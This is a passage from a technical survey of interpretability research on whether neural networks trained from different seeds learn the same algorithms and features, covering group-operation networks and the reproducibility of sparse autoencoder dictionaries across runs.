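Chughtai and colleagues then trained feed-forward networks and one-layer transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. They found their algorithm in all of them, but the representations varied. For addition modulo 113, which has 56 frequencies to draw on, the runs learned these:

| Seed | Frequencies in the transformer | Number of frequencies in the feed-forward network |
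|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 13 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | 11 |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | 15 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 10 |

Only one frequency, 56, appears in more than one transformer. Drawing the same number of frequencies at random for each transformer would produce about 1.3 such repeats on average, so transformers trained from different seeds share no more frequencies than expected by chance. Architecture also affects how many frequencies a network learns, with the transformers learning far fewer than the feed-forward networks even though the transformers have more parameters.

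The seeds agreed more on the other groups. In 50 feed-forward networks trained on $S_5$, the sign representation and the standard 4 × 4 representation were the most common, the other 4 × 4 representation and both 5 × 5 ones were rarer, and the 6 × 6 one never appeared. On $S_6$, the group of reorderings of six items, all four transformers learned the same 5 × 5 representation, and three of them also learned sign. Unlike frequencies modulo a prime, the representations of these groups differ in size and usefulness, so they are not interchangeable. Size alone does not predict which ones a network learns. The two 4 × 4 representations of $S_5$ are equally large, but the networks learned the standard one more often, even though the other performs better for the same total weight.

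Chughtai and colleagues describe these results as "mixed evidence for universality" and distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models have only general principles in common, and each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They see compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. In terms of the four levels described earlier, their networks share an algorithm but not the features it uses. They still see hope for a periodic table of features, since the list of irreducible representations serves as one for this task, though only two of the six entries appeared in their first $S_5$ network.

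### The coset account of the same networks

The claim of weak universality depends on identifying the shared algorithm correctly, and Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that Chughtai and colleagues misidentified it. They recreated the earlier setup for $S_5$ and $S_6$, trained 228 networks and found a different algorithm.

According to Stander and colleagues, each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular coset of a subgroup. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the 24 reorderings in $S_5$ that leave the item in place 5 there. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same group element gives a coset. For example, the reorderings that move the item in place 5 to place 1 form a coset of this subgroup.

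Consider a neuron that tests for this last coset. The combined reordering belongs to it if the first reordering moves the item from place 5 to some place $x$, and the second moves the item in place $x$ to place 1. The neuron receives one number from each reordering:

| Place $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reordering moves 5 to $x$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second reordering moves $x$ to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

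The numbers cancel exactly when both reorderings have the same $x$. If the first moves the item from 5 to 2 and the second moves 2 to 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second moves 4 to 1 instead, the sum is −4, and the item does not end up in place 1. The ReLU outputs 0 in both cases, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell them apart. That neuron's activation is 4 in the second case. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any reordering of five items.

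If this is right, a neuron's input from each reordering should be nearly constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Stander and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of neurons, the variance within cosets was less than a millionth of the total variance. When they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information that the ReLU discards, average loss on the $S_5$ networks fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The coset account explains this improvement, which the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues does not predict. Apart from the sign representation, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices. They think the scores match the traces because both rise with the number of cosets that the correct answer and a candidate answer share.

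Whether two seeds count as having learned different circuits also depends on the account. Neurons that test for cosets of one ten-element subgroup can appear under either of two irreducible representations, depending on the run. These are different circuits under the first account but the same circuit under the second.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The networks learn small sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The input to a neuron from an element $x$ has the form $b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a$, where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is fixed. Because $\rho(x)$ permutes the five vectors, this input takes at most five values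 as $x$ varies, and it is constant on cosets. The representation and coset accounts therefore describe two aspects of the same circuit.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by writing a program that uses it to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network without running every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their $S_5$ networks, while the earlier accounts alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, either the explanation leaves something out or the weights follow it too loosely to guarantee 95% accuracy.

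### Clock and pizza

Even for modular addition, the algorithm may depend on the architecture. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. The "clock" is the one described above, which adds angles by multiplying. The "pizza" starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line (which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in) gives the answer. This requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The scores become

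$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes some sums harder than others. Modulo 11 at frequency 1, the correct answer to 7 + 8 gets a score of 0.96. The correct answer to 10 + 5 is also 4, but it scores only 0.14 because the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. At frequency 2, it scores 0.96. Pizza networks therefore rely on several frequencies, so that one can compensate where another gives a low score. With its embeddings reduced to one circle, a pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

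The formula suggests testing how much the correct answer's score depends on $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues measured "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 when this difference explains the variation in scores and near 1 when it explains none. A transformer with ordinary attention had a value of 0.85, as expected of a clock. A transformer whose attention weighted every position equally had a value of 0.17, as expected of a pizza. When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, and some networks seemed to combine both algorithms.

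Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that counted as circular, and among deeper ones the share was 6–12%. These figures may overstate how much the networks differ, because the criterion requires each of the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to be an almost pure wave. A network with several equally strong frequencies could fail it just because those directions mix the frequencies.

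### One description for the rival accounts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock networks, pizza networks and feed-forward networks all carry out the same abstract algorithm. The paper compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

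A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it offers no useful cosets of this kind. But a neuron that follows a wave has a positive activation only for numbers near the wave's peaks, and McCracken and colleagues call this set of numbers an approximate coset. Neurons at another frequency select a different approximate coset, and a few frequencies together identify the answer. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than 0.4, where each frequency contributes at most 1. A modulus ten times larger needs only six frequencies. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

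The clock and pizza algorithms may also be closely related. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind, and looked at groups of first-layer neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed a flat disc, the shape expected of the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable by this measure. A feed-forward network that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, learned a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. The disc is a linear projection of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as one family.

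This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but the two original example networks still differed in how strongly their scores depended on $a-b$. The abstract algorithm also begins by choosing a few frequencies at random, so it supports weak universality but not the strong form. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear for every group, which would link their account to that of Stander and colleagues, but they did not test the groups in between. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies multiplication modulo $n$, where some numbers have no inverse. The transformer in that study seems to split the inputs into separate classes and use a version of the representation algorithm within each.

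### How the starting weights settle the choice

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why the seed matters in networks with one hidden layer. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest, and with its input and output waves best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others in that neuron until it is the only one left.

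*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then proved that, for every finite group, each neuron of such a network settles on a single irreducible representation, along with its complex conjugate. In groups where order does not matter, such as modular addition, every non-trivial representation is equally likely. The proof assumes a squared activation function instead of ReLU and training on the complete table of results. For groups like $S_5$, nobody can yet predict which representations training will favour, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem.

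Networks trained from different seeds can learn the same set of features even if each neuron's frequency is random. In the first of these two papers, a network with 512 neurons trained modulo 23 learned all 11 frequencies. If each neuron's frequency is chosen independently and uniformly at random, the chance that the network misses any of the 11 is about 1 in $10^{20}$. Every seed then leads to the same set of features, and only their assignment to neurons changes. The transformers of Chughtai and colleagues also had 512 neurons, but they learned only three or four of 56 frequencies.

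Learned embeddings probably account for much of the gap. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learn every frequency, while adding learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They do not know why. Strong universality, at least of the feature set, may therefore hold for one design but not another on the same task.

### From arithmetic to language models

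Separate training runs of these networks learn solutions from the same family, and the seed often determines which one. The finding that 1–5% of GPT-2 neurons recur across seeds could be consistent with this pattern, because two networks can follow the same algorithm with uncorrelated features, but it could also mean that the networks have little in common. To tell which is true, researchers would need a list of the alternative features that a language model could learn, and nobody has one.

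Chughtai and colleagues did not test language models, and there are reasons to expect a different balance there. The frequencies modulo a prime are interchangeable, so the data does not favor any of them, but a network that has to predict French text cannot replace its French feature with a German one. This should make seeds agree more on language. The larger agreement on $S_5$ and $S_6$, where the options are unequal, supports this. However, language offers many more ways to divide a subject into features, and a large model can carry out several partial methods at once, which could make seeds agree less.

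The algorithm would also be much harder to establish in a language model. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues disagreed about what their networks were doing, even though the networks were tiny, every possible input was available and the task had a complete mathematical theory. Chughtai and colleagues suggest taking a circuit that researchers have already analysed in GPT-2, which identifies the person a sentence's indirect object refers to, and looking for it in MultiBERT, a set of language models trained from different seeds.

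## Sparse autoencoders retrained on the same activations

Retraining a language model from a new seed takes a lot of compute, but training a new sparse autoencoder on a finished model takes fairly little. One group has done it 96 times for a single layer. Because the model and its activations stay the same, the overlap between the resulting dictionaries gives a benchmark for comparisons between different models.

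### Two dictionaries for one layer

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The runs all used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

They ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, because the two can diverge during training even though the decoder starts as a copy of the encoder. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents and both cosines were at least 0.7. For example, latent 5 in one dictionary might have a decoder cosine of 0.9 with latent 80 in the other. It would still not count as shared if the encoder matching paired it with latent 212, or with latent 80 at a cosine of only 0.65.

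By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The 30% overlap mentioned earlier comes from two dictionaries with 131,000 latents, fitted to a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B.

The threshold is less arbitrary here than the one for GPT-2 neurons, because the matched cosines have two separate peaks. Latents have an average cosine of 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings agree and 0.33 when they disagree. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 because it excludes more than 99% of the latents on which the matchings disagree, according to EleutherAI's first report of the experiment. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same share, since the Hungarian algorithm had already paired most latents with their nearest neighbour.

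Chance matches do not reach a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries for Pythia-70M, no latent had a match above 0.7. Without the rotation, the activations of latents that matched in every run had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best matches and at most 0.03 with those of their second-best matches. A match above 0.7 is therefore good evidence that both dictionaries contain the same feature.

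The 42% figure is less certain because the blog post gives 53% for the same model, layer, dictionary width, amount of data and threshold, and neither version explains the difference. An early version of the paper also says that close to 60% of learned features may depend on the seed, but the final version omits this.

### Nine seeds

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the same layer, for a total of nine, and matched latents between all 36 pairs. For each autoencoder, they counted the latents with no counterpart in any of the other eight. On average, these made up about 35% of its latents.

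If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a counterpart in each new run, independently of the other runs, about 1.3% ($0.58^8$) would have no counterpart in any of eight runs. The actual share is more than 25 times as large, so some latents are much less likely to recur than others. Paulo and Belrose also fitted curves to the share of unmatched latents as the number of runs grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many runs they added. However, nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

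### Width, sparsity, training time and layer

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings of the Pythia-160M autoencoders one at a time. The overlap fell when they made the dictionary wider or allowed more latents to be active on each token, and it rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last layer. In GPT-2 and SmolLM (a family of small language models), autoencoders trained on feed-forward outputs overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream, but not in Pythia.

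Lim and colleagues found that the number of active latents had a much larger effect. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M from three seeds, and counted a latent as stable if its decoder vector had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. More than two-thirds of the latents in the 256-active dictionary had died, but even among those still in use, only about 16% were stable. One likely reason is that this model's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so many different dictionaries can reconstruct it well when they can use 256 directions at a time.

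The effect of width is less consistent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK autoencoders of three widths on the residual streams of three models, using many seeds. For each latent they estimated the share of other runs that contain a match, which they call its reappearance probability. These are the percentages of latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, for five of the nine layers they tested:

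| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 43.3 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 50.9 |

Wider dictionaries often agree less, but not in every layer. The percentage fell steadily with width in five of the nine layers, rose in two, and rose and then fell in two. Differences of a few points probably mean little, because the paper gives 44.7% for layer 7 of GPT-2 at the smallest width in this comparison and 52.2% elsewhere. But the fall at the largest width in Gemma and the rise in layer 4 of Pythia are both clear.

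EleutherAI's blog post suggested that feature absorption might explain the unmatched latents. In absorption, a general latent stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent is active on them. For instance, a latent for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because another latent is active for that word. Two seeds could produce different absorptions with about the same loss. Paulo and Belrose later argued against this as the main cause. Absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but both changes increased the overlap between seeds. They also found no absorption in their own dictionaries, although the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

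### Why earlier studies found over 90%

Earlier evidence suggested that the seed hardly mattered. Paulo and Belrose cite two studies of GPT-2 in which more than 90% of latents recurred across seeds, one by Leask and colleagues and the other by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Both used smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. When Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on GPT-2, they found more overlap than with TopK.

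Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of the activation function at a fixed layer (GPT-2, layer 7) and width (16,384 latents). In their table, "variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. In the JumpReLU variant, each latent has its own learned threshold and is inactive below it.

| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% of other runs |
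|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU dictionary is far more repeatable than the TopK one but reconstructs the activations less well. Part of its stability might come from leaving out whatever is hard to reconstruct, but that can't be the full explanation. The second ReLU dictionary and the first TopK one explain about the same share of the variance, and more of the ReLU dictionary's latents recur (76% against 62%). However, the ReLU dictionary needs almost three times as many active latents to explain that share.

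Paulo and Belrose suggest that the TopK rule may be part of the cause. A tiny change in the input can alter which latent has the $k$-th largest value, so one latent jumps to zero and another switches on. These jumps may make training more likely to reach different solutions.

### Common starting weights and common data

Two sparse autoencoders can also have matching features because they started from the same weights. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one random seed to initialise every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues successfully matched features between Gemma Scope autoencoders for adjacent layers, but Paulo and Belrose think these positive results probably depend on the shared seed. When two autoencoders of the same shape start from the same weights, each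 latent in one begins with the same vector as the latent at the same index in the other. The two latents will still match after training if training moves them only slightly, or moves both in the same way. Researchers who want to know how much two layers have in common would need independently initialised autoencoders.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports a similar problem with archetypal autoencoders, a design meant to make dictionaries more repeatable by tying decoder vectors to examples from the training data. According to the paper, the improvement came from shared starting weights, not the design.

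Training every run on the same data could have a milder effect of the same kind. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same activations in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but Lim and colleagues warn that a shared order probably makes dictionaries easier to match, and they did not test a different order. Braun and colleagues varied both the starting weights and the text samples with the seed, and training was still robust across two seeds. A new sample of text therefore need not make much difference, at least for ReLU autoencoders. None of these studies checked this for TopK autoencoders, whose overlap across fully independent runs could be lower than the published figures.

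### More data after reconstruction has settled

Longer training raises the overlap, which raises the question of whether enough data would remove the disagreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly dictionaries approach a well-trained one. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched each dictionary to a reference trained on 500 million, using the double matching and the 0.7 threshold of Paulo and Belrose. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a form of TopK that fixes the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token.

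| Training tokens | BatchTopK: both matchings agree | BatchTopK: and both cosines pass 0.7 | ReLU: both matchings agree | ReLU: and both cosines pass 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality settles much earlier than the latents' directions. Ghosh and colleagues measured it by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checking how well the model still predicted text. The score is 1 if the model predicts as well as with its original activations, and 0 if it predicts as badly as with all activations set to zero. A BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 latents scored 0.979 after 5 million tokens and 0.985 after 25 million, compared with 0.987 for the reference. Someone watching only this score might stop training when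 almost none of the latents had reached their final directions.

After training on 5 million tokens, most latents in the BatchTopK dictionary have a recognisable partner in the reference, but the average decoder cosine between partners is only 0.454, so the measured overlap depends heavily on the cosine threshold. For Qwen3-8B, a larger model, the BatchTopK dictionary trained on 50 million tokens shares 73% of its features with the reference at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

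These percentages are not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia-160M, because Ghosh and colleagues compare a briefly trained dictionary with a fully trained one rather than two seeds at the same stage. They do not say whether both dictionaries started from the same weights. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which suggests that they did. Each dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, so these matches would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the starting weights were the same, independent runs would probably match even less well.

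It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from more varied data or from more training. The paper states that each activation was used once, in batches of 2,048, which would give about 2,400 updates for the smallest run and 244,000 for the reference. This contradicts its statement that the number of optimisation steps was the same for all amounts of data.

Gerasimov and colleagues followed training for much longer and did compare separate seeds. Between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that recur in almost no other run fell quickly, then levelled off at about 8%. The share that recur in nearly every run was still rising at the end, but ever more slowly. Longer training removes some of the disagreement between seeds, but apparently not all of it.

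### When two dictionaries should agree

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of the data should end up with the same features as one trained on all of it. They define the distance between two sets of decoder vectors as

$$d_D(\theta,\theta') = \min_{P}\,\big\lVert \bar D(\theta) - \bar D(\theta')\,P \big\rVert_F.$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the two autoencoders, and the columns of $\bar D$ are their decoder vectors, scaled to length 1. The matrix $P$ reorders the columns, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The distance is zero if the two dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. An equivalent distance applies to the encoders. The theorem promises that both distances shrink to zero as the amount of data grows, provided that four conditions hold:

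1. The two runs have the same objective, with the same design, preprocessing, sparsity rule and loss weights.
2. As the data grow, the average loss on each run's sample approaches the true average over all possible activations, for every setting of the weights at once.
3. Training gets closer and closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. All settings of the weights with the lowest true loss have the same encoder and decoder vectors, apart from their order, and any clearly different set of vectors has a clearly higher loss.

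In the proof, the first two conditions ensure that both runs minimise nearly the same quantity, the third ensures that both come close to its minimum, and the fourth ensures that only one dictionary comes that close.

The conditions also help explain why seeds disagree. Runs that differ only in seed share the same objective and data, so if they still disagree after very long training, the third or fourth condition must fail. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the third, because the loss of a sparse autoencoder has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve) and different starting weights lead to different ones. In that case, a better training method might find one best dictionary every time. If the fourth condition fails, several different dictionaries are equally good, and better training would not make the seeds agree. Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence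 for this, since the latents that fail to recur still occupy similar subspaces in each run.

### A useful decomposition

Paulo and Belrose present their result as a challenge to the common hope that sparse autoencoders could one day list every feature in a model. A complete list might let researchers verify safety properties, for example that a model will never lie. But if a third of a dictionary's latents appear in no other run, each run probably misses many features that another would find. Failing to find a latent for deception in one dictionary would then be poor evidence that the model does not represent deception.

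They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not an exhaustive list of the features the model really uses. On this view, an autoencoder divides the space into categories that can be divided further, and many different divisions are reasonable. Two dictionaries can then fail to match in the same way as the general and specific car neurons. Suppose one has a single latent for legal citations, while the other has three, for court names, volume numbers and dates. If the three vectors are perpendicular and the single latent is their equal mixture, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, so none of the four has a match at 0.7.

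The low overlap between runs is hard to explain by dictionary size alone. If a model had a true list of 100,000 features and each run found a random 32,768 of them, two runs would share only about 33%, even though every latent stood for a real feature. But wider dictionaries would then overlap more, because each would cover more of the list. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues in most of the layers they tested. A true list could still exist if wider dictionaries mostly add rare features that are hard to learn reliably. The seed experiments therefore don't rule out a true list, but they do show that a single TopK dictionary of the sizes now in use should not be treated as one.

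### Interpretable latents found in only one run

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched latents were mostly noise, in which case researchers could discard them and keep the rest as the model's real features. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short explanation of each latent based on examples of text that activated it. Llama then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new passages would activate the latent. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, since half of the passages activated the latent.

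Latents with counterparts in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these, with a score of 0.865, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned match in the other dictionary responds to short strings of characters inside longer words, and the two latents have an average cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples by looking for a high score in one run and a low score in the other, so the examples show that clear, unmatched latents exist, but not how common they are.

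However, a good explanation doesn't show that a latent reflects something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced all the weights in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Although these networks had learned nothing, in many settings, particularly in the larger models, autoencoders fitted to their activations produced latents whose explanations scored about as well as those from the trained models.

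Even a network with random weights turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a latent for a particular word, and such a latent is easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the interpretability scores fell to near chance.

The latents from random and trained networks did differ in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores fail to reveal this difference, not that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model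 than in a random one.

Their result weakens the argument that an unmatched latent with a good explanation must be a real feature that the other runs missed. The latent may reflect a regularity in the text that the model passes along but never uses. The same doubt applies to matched latents, and Heap and colleagues did not score the two groups separately. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues gives another reason not to rely on explanation scores. In one of their Gemma dictionaries with 16,384 latents, explanations scored 0.815 after 5 million tokens and 0.821 after 500 million, even though the latents' directions changed a great deal in between.

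Gerasimov and colleagues combined the two tests by training autoencoders from different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. The explanations again scored well, but across a wide range of similarity thresholds, a far smaller share of latents recurred in nearly every run than with the trained GPT-2, where the share was large. Recurrence across seeds can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one in a case where explanation scores cannot, although a latent that fails to recur is not necessarily meaningless.

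## Which dictionary features fail to reappear, and why

Paulo and Belrose's nine autoencoders showed that some latents are much less likely to recur than others, but estimating each latent's chance of recurring requires many more runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each token, and the autoencoders differed only in their starting weights.

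### How often each latent comes back

Gerasimov and colleagues picked one run as the anchor and searched the other 95 for each of its latents. A latent's estimated reappearance probability is then

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the anchor run, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in run $k$. The term in the sum is 1 if the closest vector in run $k$ has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with $e_i^{(0)}$, and 0 otherwise. A latent is stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four).

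The mean estimate is about 0.75, but this describes few of the latents. About 52% are stable, a separate group of about 10% is unstable, and relatively few lie in the middle. If every latent had a true probability of 0.75, the estimates would instead have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and almost all would fall between 0.62 and 0.88.

The size of the unstable group varies by layer and model. For dictionaries of this width, it fell from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, it was 0.5%.

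### What the unstable latents respond to

Stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Gerasimov and colleagues generated automatic explanations of the latents and kept those that scored above 0.7. Typical unstable latents respond to words that begin with "wr" or "Tor", while typical stable ones respond to the phrase "no longer", to reflexive pronouns, or to references back such as "as described above". The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones.

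The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled explanations, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy. It received only the explanations, with no description of what the labels meant.

To measure how much each group matters, the researchers set some latents to zero and checked how well the dictionary still reconstructed GPT-2's activations. Because unstable latents are less active, they compared removing $N$ randomly chosen stable latents with removing $4N$ unstable ones. On average, this more than compensates, since four unstable latents have about 1.6 times as many activations as one stable latent. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction much more than removing the unstable ones, which barely changed it. The result was similar when the researchers put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token loss.

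Activation size probably explains part of this gap, because stable latents more often have very large activations and the comparison corrects only for frequency. Average loss is also a poor guide to rare but important features, since a latent for deception that was active on one token in 100,000 would hardly affect it.

### Different axes for the same space

The decoder vectors of unstable latents are concentrated in fewer directions than those of stable latents, which suggests that unstable latents are not pure noise. If they were, their vectors should point in all directions about equally. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses. It equals $n$ if the vectors extend equally along $n$ perpendicular directions, and is lower if a few directions dominate. In GPT-2's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, the effective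 rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for a group of stable latents of the same size.

The next step was to compare the spaces across runs. For run $a$, they found the $r$ main directions of the unstable decoder vectors. They then projected the unstable vectors of another run, $s$, onto these directions and measured how much of their squared length remained:

$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a\to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}.$$

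$P_a(r)$ is the projection onto the directions from run $a$, and the columns of $X_s$ are the unstable vectors of run $s$. The directions from run $a$ described the vectors of run $s$ almost as well as run $s$'s own main directions. Individual unstable vectors have almost no counterparts in other runs, but each run's unstable vectors together occupy much the same subspace.

Two runs can learn features that span the same space but don't match individually. Suppose one run describes the points of a plane with axes pointing east and north, and another uses axes pointing north-east and south-east. A point 3 units east and 1 unit north is also 2.83 units north-east and 1.41 units south-east, so both descriptions are exact. Each axis is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.71, which only just passes the 0.7 threshold. In three dimensions, the cosines can all fall below the threshold.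 The vectors (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 are perpendicular to each other and span the same space as the three ordinary axes, but their highest cosine with any of those axes is 0.67, so none of them would count as a match.

The subspace in GPT-2 has far more than two dimensions, which weakens the evidence somewhat. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a typical vector in 768 dimensions. Agreement among the first few dozen directions is more informative, because 50 random directions would capture only 6.5%.

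Gerasimov and colleagues then built an artificial dataset with known features. Of its 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, though the subspace they covered was more similar across runs than chance would predict. In this setting, then, latents can be unstable even when there are true features for them to match.

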